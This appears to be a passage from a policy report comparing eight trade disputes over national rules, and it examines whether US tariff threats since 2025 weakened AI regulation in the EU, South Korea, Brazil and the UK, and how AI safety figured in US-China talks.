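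The regulators suspended the guidelines on 13 April 2015, pending amendment. Premier Li Keqiang told the US commerce secretary of the suspension in person the same day, according to a Reuters report in Gulf Times. USTR's *2015 Report to Congress China WTO Compliance* records that by November China had promised that its banks could buy equipment from any country.

Chinese banks may have had as much to do with the suspension of the guidelines as the Americans did. They ran critical systems on foreign equipment, and an analyst at the research firm Forrester told Reuters that a bank would be blamed if Chinese equipment failed. The regulators' notice cited the opinions of financial institutions. USITO's *CBRC "Secure & Controllable" Guidelines Officially Suspended* reports that a Chinese cybersecurity official gave foreign trade associations a different reason, that parts of the guidelines didn't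 match national principles. He added that the government still expected banks to improve their security.

China kept pursuing the same aim after it suspended the guidelines. In the same year, the government set a 2020 deadline for "secure and controllable" products in critical government departments, and in 2016 it adopted a Cybersecurity Law that applied much more widely. USTR's *2019 Report on China's WTO Compliance* says China "has not honored its promises". USTR had an interest in claiming a victory in 2015 and in reporting a breach in 2019, but the later laws are public and do contain the kind of requirement that China had suspended.

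### Europe's carbon charge on foreign flights

On 1 January 2012, the EU brought aviation into its emissions trading system, which requires companies to hold an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Airlines would need allowances for the whole of any flight to or from the EU, so a Chinese airline flying from Beijing to Paris would have to cover its emissions over Siberia. US airlines sued and lost in the EU's highest court in December 2011.

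The opposing governments met in Moscow in February 2012 and listed possible countermeasures. According to FIIA's *The Conflict over Aviation Emissions*, these included a WTO case, barring their airlines from taking part, and extra charges on European carriers. Russia said it might stop European airlines from flying over Siberia. Chinese airlines froze Airbus orders worth some $14 billion, according to FlightGlobal, and India threatened to raise the dispute at that year's climate talks. Congress was preparing a law that would let the US government forbid American airlines to comply.

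Economists disagreed about how much the EU stood to lose. An article on VoxEU, a policy research site, argued that the threats weren't credible because the Airbus orders were a small part of the company's income and the EU, which imported 292 billion euros of goods from China in 2011, could have retaliated severely. That is probably right about Europe as a whole, but Airbus would have lost the orders before any European retaliation had an effect, and its factories are in countries with many votes in EU decisions.

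On 9 November 2012 the council of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, set up a high-level group to work on a worldwide scheme. Three days later the EU's climate commissioner proposed to "stop the clock" on the charge for flights to and from the EU, as Mondaq recounts. The charge would come back automatically if ICAO reached no agreement by autumn 2013, according to AACO's *EU freezes the inclusion of flights to and from the EU* (2012).

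In 2013 ICAO agreed to develop its own scheme, which it adopted in 2016. The scheme makes airlines buy offsets for emissions above a baseline, which costs them much less than the EU's charge would have. The EU has repeatedly extended its exemption for flights to and from Europe, in 2023 until the end of 2026. But it has kept the charge on flights within Europe, which foreign airlines also pay. The campaign group Sandbag (2013) found that Cathay Pacific, Japan Airlines and Siberia Airlines all complied for 2012, although their governments had opposed the EU's scheme.

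Accounts differ on whether the pause was a surrender or a successful bargain. In *Is China dictating Europe's climate policy?*, the environmental group Transport & Environment concluded that China had gained a veto over European policy. It cited a letter in which the head of Airbus told China's chief aviation official that the company had helped persuade the EU to wait. Airbus was trying to recover orders from that official, so it had reason to exaggerate its role. The EU attributed the pause to progress at ICAO. Both explanations can be true, and Haßlinger's thesis on the episode takes a similar view. The EU's unilateral law put aviation emissions on the international agenda, but the pause showed that the EU couldn't credibly impose its rule on everyone else.

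### Canada's digital services tax

Digital services taxes take a few per cent of large technology companies' revenue from users in a country, whether or not the companies make a taxable profit there. Canada's took 3% of revenue above 20 million Canadian dollars. Parliament passed it in 2024 and applied it back to 2022, so the first payment, due on 30 June 2025, covered several years. American companies owed more than $2 billion, according to the Washington Examiner's *Canada caves to Trump on digital services tax*.

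The Biden administration had used the dispute procedure in the North American trade agreement against Canada's digital services tax. President Trump moved faster, breaking off trade talks on 27 June 2025 and promising to announce new tariffs within seven days, S&P Global reported. About three quarters of Canada's goods exports go to the United States, so Canada was the government most dependent on the country threatening it in these eight cases.

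Canada gave in two days later. In *Canada rescinds digital services tax to advance broader trade negotiations* (2025), the Department of Finance Canada announced that it would stop collecting the tax and introduce legislation to repeal it. In return, the United States agreed to resume talks, with a deal due by 21 July. The two countries did not reach one, and on 1 August Trump raised the tariff on many Canadian goods from 25% to 35%.

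Canada might have dropped the tax anyway. It had always said it preferred an international agreement, and Canadian business groups had campaigned against the tax for years. Daniel Béland, a political scientist at McGill University, told Fortune (2025) that the concession might have become necessary at some point in the negotiations, but he criticized Canada for making it merely to restart them. The timing leaves little doubt that the threat determined when Canada acted, and this is the clearest case of the eight.

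### Hormones in beef

In the 1980s, European governments banned growth hormones in cattle after public alarm about residues in meat. From 1989 the ban also applied to imports. The US government considered the hormones safe and American farmers used them routinely, so the ban shut out most American beef.

The United States responded to Europe's ban on hormone-treated beef in 1989 with 100% tariffs on about $93 million of European goods a year, and kept them until 1996. The United States and Canada also challenged the ban at the new WTO. In January 1998 the Appellate Body ruled against the ban because the EU hadn't based it on an adequate assessment of the risks. The EU kept the ban. The United States asked for permission to retaliate against $202 million of trade a year, and in July 1999 the WTO's arbitrators allowed $116.8 million. They allowed Canada to retaliate against 11.3 million Canadian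 dollars of trade a year.

Those sums were tiny beside the trade at issue in later disputes. The EU sold about $195 billion of goods to the United States in 1999, and the American retaliation covered roughly 0.06% of those sales. It still hurt some producers badly, because the United States put 100% tariffs on well-known luxuries such as Roquefort cheese and foie gras. But Roquefort makers didn't turn against the ban. That August, a sheep farmer named José Bové led a group that took apart a half-built McDonald's in southern France to protest the tariffs, and he became a national celebrity.

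The ban is still in place. In 2003 the EU adopted new legislation that it said complied with the ruling, and a second round of litigation ended in 2008 without settling whether it did. Under a 2009 deal, the EU opened a duty-free quota of 20,000 tonnes a year for high-quality beef from cattle that had never received the hormones, later raised to 45,000 tonnes, and the United States wound down its tariffs. Exporters from Australia, Uruguay and elsewhere could also use the quota, and took a growing share. After the United States threatened to restore the tariffs, a 2019 agreement reserved 35,000 of the 45,000 tonnes for American beef, phased in over seven years.

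Europe kept the rule its consumers wanted, although the WTO had found against it. American ranchers gained a market there if they were willing to certify that their cattle met the rule.

The usual explanation for the EU's persistence is strong public support, and mad cow disease had made Europeans more nervous about beef in the 1990s. The WTO's limit on retaliation may have mattered just as much. Arbitrators cap the penalty at the value of the trade the winning side has lost, so the EU knew that keeping the ban would cost it no more than $116.8 million. Section 301 sets no such cap, so a government threatened under it can't assume it would hold out as the EU did over beef.

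### European data protection

The EU's Data Protection Directive, which took effect in October 1998, restricted the transfer of personal data to countries without "adequate" protection. The United States had privacy laws for particular industries but no general one. Taken literally, the directive could have stopped an American company from sending its European employees' payroll records to its own head office.

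In this dispute, European regulators could block the flow of data, and American officials raised the possibility of a WTO complaint. Neither side carried out its threat during the negotiations, because a cut-off would have hurt businesses on both sides of the Atlantic.

The result was the Safe Harbor arrangement of July 2000. An American company could register with the US Department of Commerce and promise to follow a list of privacy principles, and the European Commission would then treat its privacy protection as adequate. The Federal Trade Commission could punish companies that broke their promise. The European Parliament objected that the protection was too weak, but the European Commission went ahead.

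Safe Harbor lasted 15 years, until the EU's highest court struck it down in October 2015. More than 4,000 companies had been using it. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, had brought the case, relying on Snowden's disclosures about American surveillance. The court struck down the replacement, the Privacy Shield, in July 2020, in a second Schrems case. The third version, adopted in 2023, survived its first challenge in September 2025, in the EU's General Court.

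From the start, the directive let the Commission declare a country's protection adequate. That made a compromise much easier, so European resolve doesn't fully explain the outcome. American negotiators twice won a concession from the Commission, and both times it was struck down by judges, whom a trade ministry can't instruct. Governments that settle a dispute over AI safety rules could face the same problem if the settlement gives up something that a court considers a legal right.

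### France's digital services tax

France introduced a 3% digital services tax in July 2019. It applies to companies with at least 750 million euros of worldwide digital revenue and 25 million euros in France, most of which are American. USTR opened a Section 301 investigation before the law was signed. In December it found the tax unreasonable and discriminatory, and proposed tariffs of up to 100% on $2.4 billion of French goods, including champagne, cheese and handbags.

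France then suspended collection of its digital services tax for most of 2020 while countries negotiated a worldwide agreement at the OECD on taxing large companies. USTR settled on a smaller tariff, 25% on $1.3 billion of goods, and suspended it before it took effect. France started collecting again at the end of 2020. In October 2021 the two governments, with Austria, Italy, Spain and the UK, agreed that the European taxes would stay until the OECD agreement replaced them, and the United States withdrew its tariffs.

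The OECD agreement never took effect, so France kept the tax, and the threats resumed under Trump. On 15 June 2026 he said he would put a 100% tariff on French wine and champagne unless France dropped the tax. It was the third such threat, according to China Daily's *Trump repeats wine tariff threat in row with France* (2026). President Macron refused, saying that Europe and the United States had just concluded a tariff agreement and needed stability (Xinhua, *Trump threatens 100 pct tariff on French wines, champagnes*, 2026). French wine already faced a 15% tariff, which French officials had been lobbying to remove.

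The United States took 21% of France's wine and spirits exports in 2025, according to the South China Morning Post's *Trump threatens 100% tariff on French wines over digital tax* (2026). Those sales were worth about 3 billion euros. If the tariff ended all of them and France lost 15 cents on each euro, the rate in the invented example of the exporting country, the loss would be 450 million euros a year. France's digital tax brings in roughly 750 million. By this rough estimate, France should keep the tax even if it is certain to lose those sales, though the winemakers would disagree.

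Trump made a much larger threat later that month, a 100% tariff "on any and all goods" from any country that imposed a digital tax, whatever its trade deal said, according to China Daily's *EU stands firm despite new US tariff threats* (2026). Law360's *Trump Threatens 100% Tariff For EU Nations Planning DSTs* describes the targets as EU countries planning new taxes, and Germany had begun drafting one at the end of 2025. The European Commission answered that such taxes apply to all large companies, wherever they are from, and promised to respond "swiftly and decisively".

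A tariff like that would have been hard to impose quickly. The Supreme Court had struck down the president's emergency tariffs in February, and no remaining law offered an obvious way to put a 100% tariff on all of a country's goods overnight. France's refusal therefore took less nerve than it seems. French governments also had support at home. In October 2025 the lower house of parliament voted to double the rate to 6%, against the government's advice, although the rate was still 3% in June 2026.

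Several other countries had digital services taxes that the US opposed, so they offer a fairer comparison than the beef and computer disputes. USTR found against Austria, India, Italy, Spain, Turkey and the UK in 2021, but suspended tariffs on all six. The UK kept its 2% tax in its May 2025 trade deal with Trump. India abolished its levies in two steps, in August 2024 and April 2025, while seeking a trade deal. New Zealand withdrew its bill for such a tax in May 2025. The same US complaint therefore led to repeal in Canada and India but almost no change in the UK, France or Austria.

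### Comparing the cases

The table sets out five things that might explain the results. The export shares are approximate and refer to goods.

| Case | Exports to the threatening side | Support at home | Who made the rule | In force? | Negotiated substitute | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAPI | 21% | Mixed | China alone | No | Review by standards bodies | Suspended; returned for phones |
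| Green Dam | 18% | Weak | China alone | No | None | Dropped for private buyers |
| Bank software | 17% | Banks opposed | China alone | Barely | Promise to revise | Suspended; aim kept in later laws |
| Flight emissions | Over a third, to many objectors | Divided | 27 EU states | Yes, but no payment due yet | ICAO scheme | Limited to flights within Europe |
| Canadian digital tax | About 75% | Divided | Canada alone; others had similar taxes | Yes, but no payment made | None | Dropped |
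| Hormone-treated beef | About a quarter | Strong | 12 European states at first | Yes | Beef quota | Kept |
| EU data protection | About a quarter | Strong | 15 EU states at first | Yes, but not applied to US transfers | Safe Harbor | Kept, with an exception |
| French digital tax | 8% | Strong | France; others had similar taxes | Yes | OECD agreement, never in effect | Kept |

Dependence on the other side's market explains the extreme cases but very little in between. Canada had by far the most to lose and gave in within two days, while France had the least to lose and held out. But the EU defended its beef ban even though it sold a larger share of its exports to the United States at the time than China did when it suspended WAPI.

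Domestic support fits all eight results, but that fit is a reason for suspicion, because rules that survive tend to look popular afterwards and anyone rating their support already knows the outcome. For example, the European Parliament had backed the aviation charge by a large majority, and if the charge had survived, the rating might well have been "strong" instead of "divided".

Rules seem more likely to survive trade threats when more governments back them. Four of the five rules that gave way belonged to a single government, while more than one government backed each of the three that survived. The exception is the aviation charge, which gave way despite having 27 countries behind it. More than 20 governments objected to that charge, while two objected to the beef ban, which survived. Perhaps the balance between supporters and objectors matters more than the number on either side.

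Whether the rule was already operating looks like a more promising explanation. In all five cases where the government retreated, it did so before the rule had taken full effect or before anyone had paid. Withdrawing a rule is easy at that stage, because no ministry depends on the revenue and no company has paid to comply and so wants its competitors to pay too. India, which is not in the table, is a counterexample because it gave up one of its levies after collecting it since 2016.

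Negotiated substitutes affected how disputes ended more than who won. They let the EU retreat on aviation and the United States stop retaliating over beef without losing face. The OECD negotiations kept the French tax dispute quiet for about four years but never produced a tax that could replace France's.

We can't tell from eight chosen cases which of these factors matters. A factor that has no influence but is present in three of the eight would match the three survivors exactly by luck one time in 56, because there are 56 ways to pick three cases from eight. With five such factors to try, the chance that at least one matches is about 9%. Looser matches are much more likely. Full operation, for example, is present in only two cases, both of them survivors. A factor with no influence that is present in two cases would fit that pattern by luck about 11% of the time, and with five such factors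 to try, the chance that at least one does rises above 40%.

The cases aren't independent. Three of the five retreats were China's, and Chinese regulators can suspend a rule with a notice, whereas the EU usually needs its Parliament and member states to agree. The disputes are also well known, and several come from USTR's lists of successes and grievances, so they have the same selection problem as the larger counts.

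The rules also differed in who benefited, which bears directly on AI safety. The beef ban and the data rules mainly protected people in the countries that made them, and revenue from the French tax goes to the French treasury. Of the eight rules, only the aviation charge mostly benefited the rest of the world, and the EU gave up the part that covered the most emissions. This fits the prediction that governments are more likely to give up a threatened safety rule when most of its benefits go to other countries. But it is only one case, and this sixth factor was chosen after the results were known.

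## Has trade pressure weakened AI rules since 2025?

The EU postponed part of its AI Act in July 2026, after a year and a half of repeated US tariff threats over European technology laws. But American officials aimed most of those threats at laws other than the AI Act, and Europe had its own reasons to want more time.

Trade pressure can lead a government to withdraw a rule, soften it or enforce it late, or never propose it. The EU softened the AI Act by postponing it, and most of the debate is about why.

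### What the United States objected to

On 21 February 2025 President Trump signed a memorandum threatening tariffs on countries whose digital taxes, fines or regulations burdened American companies. The White House's fact sheet singled out two European laws, according to Skadden's *Trump Revives and Expands the Battle Over Digital Services Taxes* (2025). The Digital Markets Act (DMA) limits how the largest online platforms can use their market power, for example by barring them from ranking their own services above competitors'. The Digital Services Act (DSA) requires platforms to deal with illegal content. Six of the seven companies designated under the DMA are American, according to Küsters's *Making Enforcement Negotiable?* (2026), though the law's size thresholds apply to companies of any nationality.

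In July 2025, the EU and the United States struck a trade deal that set a 15% tariff on most European goods. Their joint statement of 21 August committed them "to address unjustified digital trade barriers" (quoted in the German Marshall Fund's *The EU’s Digital Markets Act and Digital Services Act*). Four days later, Trump threatened new tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries with digital taxes or rules that he considered discriminatory. Euronews (2025) called this threat more alarming than his earlier ones because it came after the deal.

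The deal didn't cover steel and aluminium, which have faced a 50% American tariff since June 2025. On 24 November 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in Brussels that the United States could cut that tariff if the EU softened its enforcement of digital rules, as Corlin (2025) reported in *US to cut steel tariffs only if EU agrees*. Diplomats call this issue linkage, which means making progress on one subject depend on another. Teresa Ribera, the European Commission vice-president for competition, called it blackmail, according to RazomUA's *EU commissioner accuses US of blackmail over EU digital rules*.

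In December USTR threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies and named several, including SAP, Spotify and the French AI developer Mistral. USTR also said it would treat other countries the same way if they followed an "EU-style strategy", according to CEPA's *USTR Bares Its Claws on Euro Tech Rules*. The threat therefore also applied to governments that hadn't yet written such rules.

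By April 2026 the EU and the US were discussing the Digital Markets Act (DMA). The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, agreed to a "digital dialogue" but said, "We cannot give anything that concerns our legislation" (Corlin and Tadeo, 2026, *We are ready to discuss digital rules with the US*). The steel tariff did not change.

### The Google fine and the promised investigation

On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google 890 million euros under the Digital Markets Act (DMA). It had found violations in how Google ranked search results and in its "anti-steering" rules, which stop app developers from directing customers to offers elsewhere, according to *Trump threatens EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine* (Campbell, 2026). The fine was about 0.25% of the yearly revenue of Google's parent company, while the DMA allows up to 10%.

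The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, quickly responded that "a real dialogue can only take place during a ceasefire", in USTR's *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the European Union Creating Uncertainty* (2026). Greer also criticized two other DMA actions, on Google's Android system and its search service, but didn't mention the AI Act. Twenty-five members of Congress had already written to Trump asking for trade investigations, as Foo (2026) reported in *US lawmakers urge Trump to act against EU tech rules*. Their letter was about the DMA and the DSA, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *US lawmakers press Trump to open trade probe into EU tech rules*.

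On 24 July Trump announced a Section 301 investigation of the EU. CBS News' *Trump says U.S. will investigate EU trade practices* reported that he accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and taxpayers.

USTR does not appear to have opened that investigation or to have published the required notice by 6 December. In August Covington still described the case as something USTR "may initiate". The case therefore has no official scope that could include the AI Act, and the complaints that led to the announcement were about platforms. Trump made a similar threat in September 2025, after the EU fined Google 2.95 billion euros in an antitrust case, and no investigation followed then either.

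USTR's existing cases against the EU formally concern forced labour and excess manufacturing capacity, but USTR could settle either in exchange for concessions on digital rules.

The US threat over steel tariffs is also still in place. In October the United States repeated that it would not lower tariffs on steel and some other goods unless the EU softened its enforcement of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), according to a POLITICO report quoted by Penfrat (2026). The tariffs were still as high as 50% on 1 December, according to Paternoster's *Will the EU stand firm as US tariff tensions escalate?* (2026).

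### Did the threats delay the AI Act?

The EU delayed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which the Commission proposed on 19 November 2025. These rules cover AI used in areas such as hiring, education, credit decisions, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Their start date moved back 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The rules for AI in products already covered by safety laws, such as medical devices and machinery, were delayed by a year, to August 2028.

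| Date | American pressure | European AI rules |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Memorandum on foreign digital rules | Commission plans to withdraw an AI liability proposal |
| July–August 2025 | Trade deal, then a new tariff threat | Commission rules out a pause; duties for general-purpose models begin |
| November 2025 | Steel relief offered for softer digital enforcement (24th) | Commission proposes the delay (19th) |
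| December 2025 | Threat against European service companies | Parliament and governments consider the proposal |
| May 2026 | Talks on digital rules continue | Parliament and governments agree on the delay (7th) |
| July 2026 | Trump announces an investigation (24th) | The delay is signed (8th) and takes effect (27th) |

The timing is compatible with American influence on the EU's delay but isn't much evidence for it. Trump's July announcement can't have caused the law, which the EU had already signed, and Lutnick made the steel offer five days after the Commission's proposal, too late to have prompted it. But the February memorandum and the August threat came before the proposal, and legislators agreed to the delay while the steel offer was open.

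The duties the EU postponed did not include those for general-purpose AI models. Those were the obvious ones to delay if the aim was to please the United States, because American companies make most of the leading models. Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that the American mission to the EU had written to the Commission to object to a draft code of practice for these models. The Commission still published the final code that July, and the duties began on 2 August 2025.

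The Omnibus did not suspend or defer those duties, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*. Developers must document their models, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Those with the most powerful models must also test them for dangerous behaviour, reduce any serious risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These are the parts of the Act that matter most for AI safety evaluations. The Commission's power to fine developers who break them was due to begin in August 2026. The Act's bans on certain uses also stayed in force, and legislators added a ban on apps that make fake nude images of people.

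The high-risk rules also apply to American companies, but they heavily burden European banks, manufacturers, hospitals and employers. Europe postponed the rules its own companies found most difficult and kept those that mostly affect American companies, which is roughly the opposite of what a concession to the United States would look like.

However, a government under trade pressure may offer whatever concession is easiest for it, such as a delay it already wanted. Europe's trade negotiators could then have pointed to the Omnibus as a sign of good will. Eunews (2025) wrote at the time of Lutnick's visit that the simplification package already "winks at US multinationals". If the Omnibus was meant as a concession, Europe got very little in return. Four weeks after the proposal, USTR threatened European service companies, and the steel tariff hasn't changed.

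### Europe's own reasons

The Commission's main explanation was that the standards and authorities needed to apply the Act weren't ready. The Act sets general requirements and leaves the details to technical standards. A company that follows an official standard is presumed to comply. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025, and they missed the deadline. Some member states were also late in appointing the authorities and testing bodies that would apply the rules. The preamble to the Council of the EU's final text refers to "certain implementation challenges".

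The original proposal supports this explanation. The Commission wanted the high-risk rules to start some months after it confirmed that the standards and guidance were ready, or on a final date at the latest. If the Commission had only wanted to please Washington, it would have had no reason to tie the delay to the standards bodies' progress. Parliament and the member states later replaced this arrangement with fixed dates.

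Unfinished standards don't fully explain the delay, because the EU could have kept the original date and told regulators to be lenient at first. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked in an open letter for a two-year pause. American technology companies also lobbied for looser rules. After the May 2026 agreement, Reuters' *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules* (2026) reported that critics said Europe was "caving in to Big Tech". The effect of this lobbying is hard to separate from that of trade pressure, since the same companies lobbied in both Washington and Brussels.

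Europe was worried about its competitiveness before the American threats began. In September 2024, Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, published an influential report that blamed Europe's slow growth partly on heavy regulation. EU leaders called for simpler laws that autumn, around the time of the American election and before Trump took office. The Commission has since proposed ten "Omnibus" packages, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, covering subjects such as agriculture, defence and chemicals. American threats can't explain most of these packages. When negotiators agreed on the AI changes, the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026) again presented them as part of this simplification programme.

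The best evidence for American influence is the Commission's change of position. On 4 July 2025 its spokesman said there would be no pause and no grace period, but four months later it proposed a delay. The trade deal, the August threat and a speech in which Draghi called for a pause on the high-risk rules all came between the two, while the standards fell further behind schedule. On 7 November the Financial Times quoted a senior EU official who said that Brussels had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on adjustments to the AI Act. This comes close to confirming that the two sides discussed the Act, but it doesn't show that the discussions affected the decision.

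European officials have denied that trade pressure weakened the rules. Henna Virkkunen, who oversees digital policy at the Commission, told the same newspaper in February 2025 that the EU was cutting rules to be more competitive, not because of the United States. Šefčovič promised in December to protect the EU's "tech sovereignty", according to Bloomberg's *EU Pushes Back Against US Effort to Change Bloc’s Tech Rules* (2025). These denials carry limited weight, because European politicians don't want to be seen obeying Washington. Officials said privately in November 2025 that they expected the Commission to keep trying to calm American concerns about the DMA and the DSA, as Thomas reported in *EU To Dilute Digital Act Despite Tough Words*.

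In the European Parliament's *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026), members warned that outside interference could dilute European standards and that excessive regulation could harm innovation.

Europe would probably have delayed the high-risk rules even without American threats. The standards were late, its own companies wanted the delay, and its leaders had already decided to cut regulation. Trade pressure may have made the delay longer or easier to pass, but nobody has shown that it did.

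The clearest withdrawal of an AI rule has an even weaker link to trade. In 2022 the Commission proposed a directive to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue. On 11 February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Some people saw a connection to trade because Vice-President Vance criticised European technology rules at a summit in Paris the same day, but the Commission would have prepared its list of withdrawals earlier. The memorandum on digital rules came ten days after the announcement.

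### Has Europe enforced its rules more gently?

American pressure is more likely to affect enforcement than legislation, because the Commission can slow a case without asking Parliament to change a law. The Digital Markets Act is a test of this. In April 2026 the Commission reviewed the act and concluded that it didn't need revision. Küsters used a university database of official documents to examine how the Commission had enforced it.

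Between March 2024, when the DMA's duties began, and Trump's inauguration in January 2025, the Commission issued 1.34 formal enforcement decisions a month. From the inauguration until May 2026 it issued 0.85 a month, 37% fewer. Press releases rose by 42%. Public workshops, where competitors and campaigners can question a company's compliance, fell from 12 to four. In 2025 the Commission also prepared a large fine in the Google search case but did not issue it, reportedly because commissioners intervened after American diplomatic pressure.

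The fall in the rate of decisions is based on small numbers, as the rates imply about 14 decisions in each period, the first lasting 10.5 months and the second 16.5. If decisions arrived at random at a steady rate, a drop at least that large would appear about one time in six. The first period also includes the launch of the law, when the Commission opened five investigations at once. If the database counts those five as decisions, leaving them out reduces the first period to nine, or 0.86 a month, and the fall disappears. A law's early years may also be busier than later ones. Küsters calls the pattern consistent with political influence but not proof of it.

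The European Commission fined Apple 500 million euros and Meta 200 million in April 2025, three months after Trump took office, and fined X under the Digital Services Act in December. It fined Google in July 2026, after Küsters had described that fine as stuck. The Commission therefore seems to have delayed at least one decision for trade reasons, then made it anyway despite the damage to its relations with Washington.

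Under EU law, the Commission may choose which cases to take first, but according to Küsters it may not ignore a confirmed violation for reasons unrelated to the DMA. A court could annul a decision made mainly for another purpose, though that purpose would be difficult to prove. The same limit should apply to the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which the Commission enforces itself. The risk for AI safety is that the Commission could investigate a developer slowly, or accept a thin safety report, without ever making a decision that anyone could challenge.

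### South Korea

South Korea's trade deal with the United States addresses digital rules more than Europe's does. In a November 2025 joint fact sheet, Korea promised not to discriminate against American companies in its rules on digital services, including online platforms. Greer told Congress in April 2026 that USTR was "holding their feet to the fire" and could use Section 301 if needed, according to IELP Blog's *Jamieson Greer on Not Getting Fooled by Discriminatory EU Tech Regulations* (2026). The Korea Times (2026) reported that he also wanted "outcomes" on digital rules from Australia and the EU.

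Trade pressure delayed platform regulation in Korea. The governing party wanted a law against abuses by dominant platforms, similar in aim to the EU's Digital Markets Act, but in the summer of 2025 it held the bill back during tariff negotiations. Korean officials were fairly open about the reason. Platform rules also had opponents in Korea, including its own internet companies, but this is still a much clearer effect of trade pressure than anything that happened to the EU's AI Act.

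Korea's AI Basic Act, by contrast, took effect on schedule on 22 January 2026, after parliament passed it in December 2024. Companies must tell users when they are dealing with AI, label some AI-generated content and take extra care with "high-impact" uses such as health care. Developers of models trained with very large amounts of computing power must assess and reduce safety risks. Large foreign companies must appoint a representative in Korea.

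South Korea's government promised not to impose fines under the AI Basic Act for at least the first year. Korean start-ups had been asking for more time, so the delay is not clear evidence of a concession to American pressure. The maximum fine is only 30 million won, or about 20,000 dollars, which gives American developers little reason to ask Washington for help. The US Trade Representative has complained about Korean rules on AI procurement and security certification, but there is little sign of a threat against the Act's safety duties.

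The one Section 301 petition that names Korea's digital policy concerns Coupang, a New York-listed online retailer that does most of its business in Korea. Korean authorities investigated the company after a large leak of customer data. USTR's May 2026 list, *Section 301 Investigations*, shows the case as a petition, not an investigation USTR had opened. The threat of an investigation still puts some pressure on Korean regulators as they decide how hard to pursue Coupang.

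### Brazil accepted the tariff

Brazil has suffered more than any other country for refusing to yield to US trade pressure. In July 2025, on Trump's direct instruction, USTR opened a Section 301 investigation into Brazil's policies on digital trade and electronic payments, as well as ethanol, corruption, intellectual property and deforestation. Two months later, Brazil adopted a law to protect children online, and its government proposed a bill to regulate competition in digital markets.

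USTR ruled against Brazil in June 2026. A 25% tariff took effect on 22 July, although Covington notes exemptions for aircraft, medicines and many farm products. Some goods face a total of 37.5% because the forced-labour tariff also applies to them. Brazil took the case to the WTO.

Brazil could hold out more easily than Canada could have kept its digital tax. The United States buys only about 12% of Brazil's exports, and President Lula's approval ratings rose after the first threats. The case also covered so many subjects that dropping the digital rules alone might not have ended it, so Brazil had less reason to drop them. None of the rules in dispute was about AI safety, so the dispute doesn't show whether a government would accept a 25% tariff to keep a test for dangerous models.

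### Rules that nobody proposes

Several governments may have given up plans for AI rules since 2025, but it's hard to tell which of them did, or why. Researchers can date a withdrawal, compare two versions of a softened law or count fines, but they have no similar evidence for a rule that a ministry never proposed.

The UK comes closest to a visible example. Ministers had planned a bill requiring developers to submit their most powerful models to the AI Security Institute for testing. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they had delayed it, partly to align with the Trump administration. At the time, the UK was seeking a trade deal with the United States, which it got that May. It also wanted AI companies to invest in Britain, and ministers were in a separate dispute over copyright. By the end of 2025 the government had neither introduced the bill nor published a draft, so nobody can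 say which tests it would have required or whether American objections removed any of them.

A written promise in a trade agreement doesn't necessarily show that trade pressure changed a policy. In the August 2025 joint statement, the EU confirmed that it would not introduce network usage fees, which would make large internet companies pay telecom operators for the traffic they generate. But many European governments already opposed the fees.

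One way to look for rules that governments never proposed because of trade pressure would be to compare countries that had similar plans but depend on the American market to different degrees. If the more dependent countries proposed fewer rules after February 2025, that would suggest trade pressure had an effect. But few governments had firm plans in 2024 for binding rules on the most powerful models, and with so few countries to compare, a change of minister in one of them could produce the same pattern. Countries that depend heavily on the American market may also differ in other ways, such as having closer security ties with the United States.

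USTR's December 2025 warning to governments considering an "EU-style strategy" makes the effect of trade pressure harder to document, because those governments can avoid a dispute by leaving a clause out. The head of Airbus gave a written account of the pressure in the aviation dispute, but people who leave out a clause have little reason to do the same.

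## What happens when AI safety talks share a table with trade talks?

Trade conflict can also give governments a reason to talk. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, largely to keep a tariff truce going, and each time the two sides also discussed the risks of advanced AI. They have promised an alert channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, and have reached a spoken understanding about military decisions. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who announced much of this, also speaks for the American side on the truce.

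### From Busan to Beijing

The truce dates from 30 October 2025, when the two presidents met in Busan, South Korea. China agreed to suspend its new rare-earth controls for a year and promised to buy American soybeans. US Trade Representative Greer had called the controls a "global supply-chain power grab", according to The Standard's *Bessent blast Chinas rare earths curbs urge Beijing not to implement them*. Trump halved the 20% tariff he had imposed on Chinese goods over fentanyl. He also suspended for a year a month-old rule extending American export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on a US blacklist.

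The US government had justified the blacklist rule on national security grounds, then gave it up to get rare earths. People who worry that AI safety measures could become bargaining chips can cite this as a recent example.

AI safety hardly came up in Busan. China's foreign ministry listed AI among several areas where the two countries could cooperate, and the White House's list of results had nothing on it. But the truce did lead to plans for more meetings. In November 2025, Bessent predicted as many as four meetings between the presidents in 2026, as both sides tried to preserve the truce (Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Says Trump and Xi May Meet Four Times Next Year* (2025)).

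AI was a separate agenda item in Beijing in May 2026. Lawder (2026) reported in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that the delegations discussed guardrails and planned a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. Bessent said it was "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead over China in AI, and that China wanted to discuss guardrails because of this lead. If he is right, American controls on AI chips help the safety talks by helping to preserve that lead.

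The Beijing summit also set up two economic bodies. The Board of Trade manages trade in goods that neither side considers sensitive, which excludes advanced chips. The Board of Investment is a forum for matters such as American companies' access to the Chinese market. Neither board has a role in AI safety, so although the same leaders and Treasury secretary deal with both subjects, no single committee does.

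### Washington in September

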